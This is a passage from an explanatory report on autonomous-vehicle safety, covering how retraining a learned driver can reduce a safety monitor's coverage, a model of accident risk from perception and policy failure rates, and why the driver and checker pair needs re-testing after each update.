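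If training only removed the driver's errors, the monitor's coverage could fall, but the whole car could not become less safe. The car can become less safe only if the driver also starts making new errors that the monitor misses.

The drop in coverage is too large to be chance. The increase in crashes is less certain, because each version had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level, and a difference like the one in heavy traffic would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the fifth version did worse than the second at all four levels, averaging 0.174 crashes per kilometre with the monitor. Engineers who assumed coverage was unchanged since the second version would have predicted 0.107.

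Terrosi and colleagues offer this to show that the effect exists, not to estimate how common it is. Their driver crashed every one to four kilometres, and they trained it only once. The car with the monitor also became safer between the first and fifth versions at every traffic level. However, the monitor's false alarms could not cause crashes in this design, whereas on a real road a driver that learned bolder manoeuvres might set off emergency braking and be hit from behind.

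The earlier example shows how the same thing could happen to a much better car. Suppose training halves the errors the checker can detect but leaves the five that blind it unchanged. The last column adds two new errors that also blind it.

| Per million miles | Before training | After training | After training, with two new blinding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker can detect | 95 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
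| Errors that blind the checker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| All errors by the driver | 100 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| Errors that get through | 5.95 | 5.48 | 7.48 |
| Coverage | 94% | 90% | 86% |

In the middle column, the driver is almost twice as good, but the car is only 8% safer. A company that still assumed 94% coverage would expect about 3.1 errors to get past the checker instead of 5.5. In the last column, the driver is still much better than before, but the car is about a quarter less safe.

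### From failure rates to accident risk

A developer also needs to know how low the remaining failure rate has to be. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, estimate this with a model of a car that moves at random between eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is at a junction or between junctions, whether it is travelling faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They take the rates of moving between states from recordings of human drivers.

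Accidents can happen only when the car has to brake, and they count as serious if the car is going fast. Perception may briefly miss the hazard, or the driving policy may respond badly to a hazard that perception has detected. The policy's failure rate covers the planner and its safety monitor together. The table gives the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving.

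| What can fail | How often | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | Overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception only | Overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | About 0.01% | About 0.01% |
| Policy and monitor only | 10⁻⁵ per hour of braking for hazards | 1.2% | About 2% |
| Policy and monitor only | 10⁻⁶ per hour of braking for hazards | About 0.1% | About 0.2% |

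Risk falls roughly in proportion to the policy's failure rate, so a monitor that really caught nine errors in ten would cut risk about tenfold. Popov and colleagues regard the third row as poor safety, although at 60 km/h it means one serious accident in about 45 million kilometres. They estimate that human drivers travel several million kilometres between injuries and hundreds of millions between deaths, so how the car compares depends on how many of its serious accidents would kill someone. The model leaves out accidents that even a perfect car could not avoid.

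Popov and colleagues conclude that the policy's failure rate matters far more than perception misses, but this depends on how their model treats a miss. In the model, the car always detects the hazard eventually, after an average delay of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds. Most of the calculations also assume that no accident can happen during that delay, so an accident requires perception and policy to fail on the same hazard. In practice, a car that does not recognise a closed lane may never recognise it, and its checker may not either. The low figures in the first two rows apply to brief lapses, not to faults that the car and its checker share.

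The failure rate of the combined policy and monitor is also hard to establish. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours of driving without a failure to brake for a hazard. Testing the two parts separately and multiplying the results would be quicker, but it is unsafe unless the developer measured the monitor's coverage on the version of the policy now in the car.

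### Testing the pair again after each update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to reassess the whole system every time the learned part changes. This applies even when the checker is made of fixed rules. REDriver and the five-rule guard on TFv6 would still run after the driver is updated, but they could prevent a different share of failures.

To detect the change, the developer has to let the new driver run in simulation without the checker, collect its failures and replay them with the checker on, as Terrosi and colleagues did. Stored failures from the old driver would not reveal the change, because the checker would catch 94% of them again. Telling 94% coverage from 90% takes at least several hundred failures. In the example above, collecting 500 failures would take 5 million miles with the old driver and 9.5 million with the new one.

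Waymo has the capacity for this, since it simulates billions of miles and can generate artificial camera and laser data for them. But Waymo says the same foundation model powers the driver, the simulator and the Critic, a program that looks for bad driving in the results. If that model handles some kind of lane closure badly, the simulator may rarely produce such closures and the Critic may not flag the driver's mistakes in them. Human reviewers and independently written test scenes would reduce this risk, and Waymo uses human judgement to decide whether a release is ready.

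Driving on real roads does not depend on the simulator, but it is slow to reveal a bad update. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would need a month or two to distinguish a rate of 7.5 missed errors per million miles from a rate of 5.5, even if it recorded every missed error. The company may have released another version by then.
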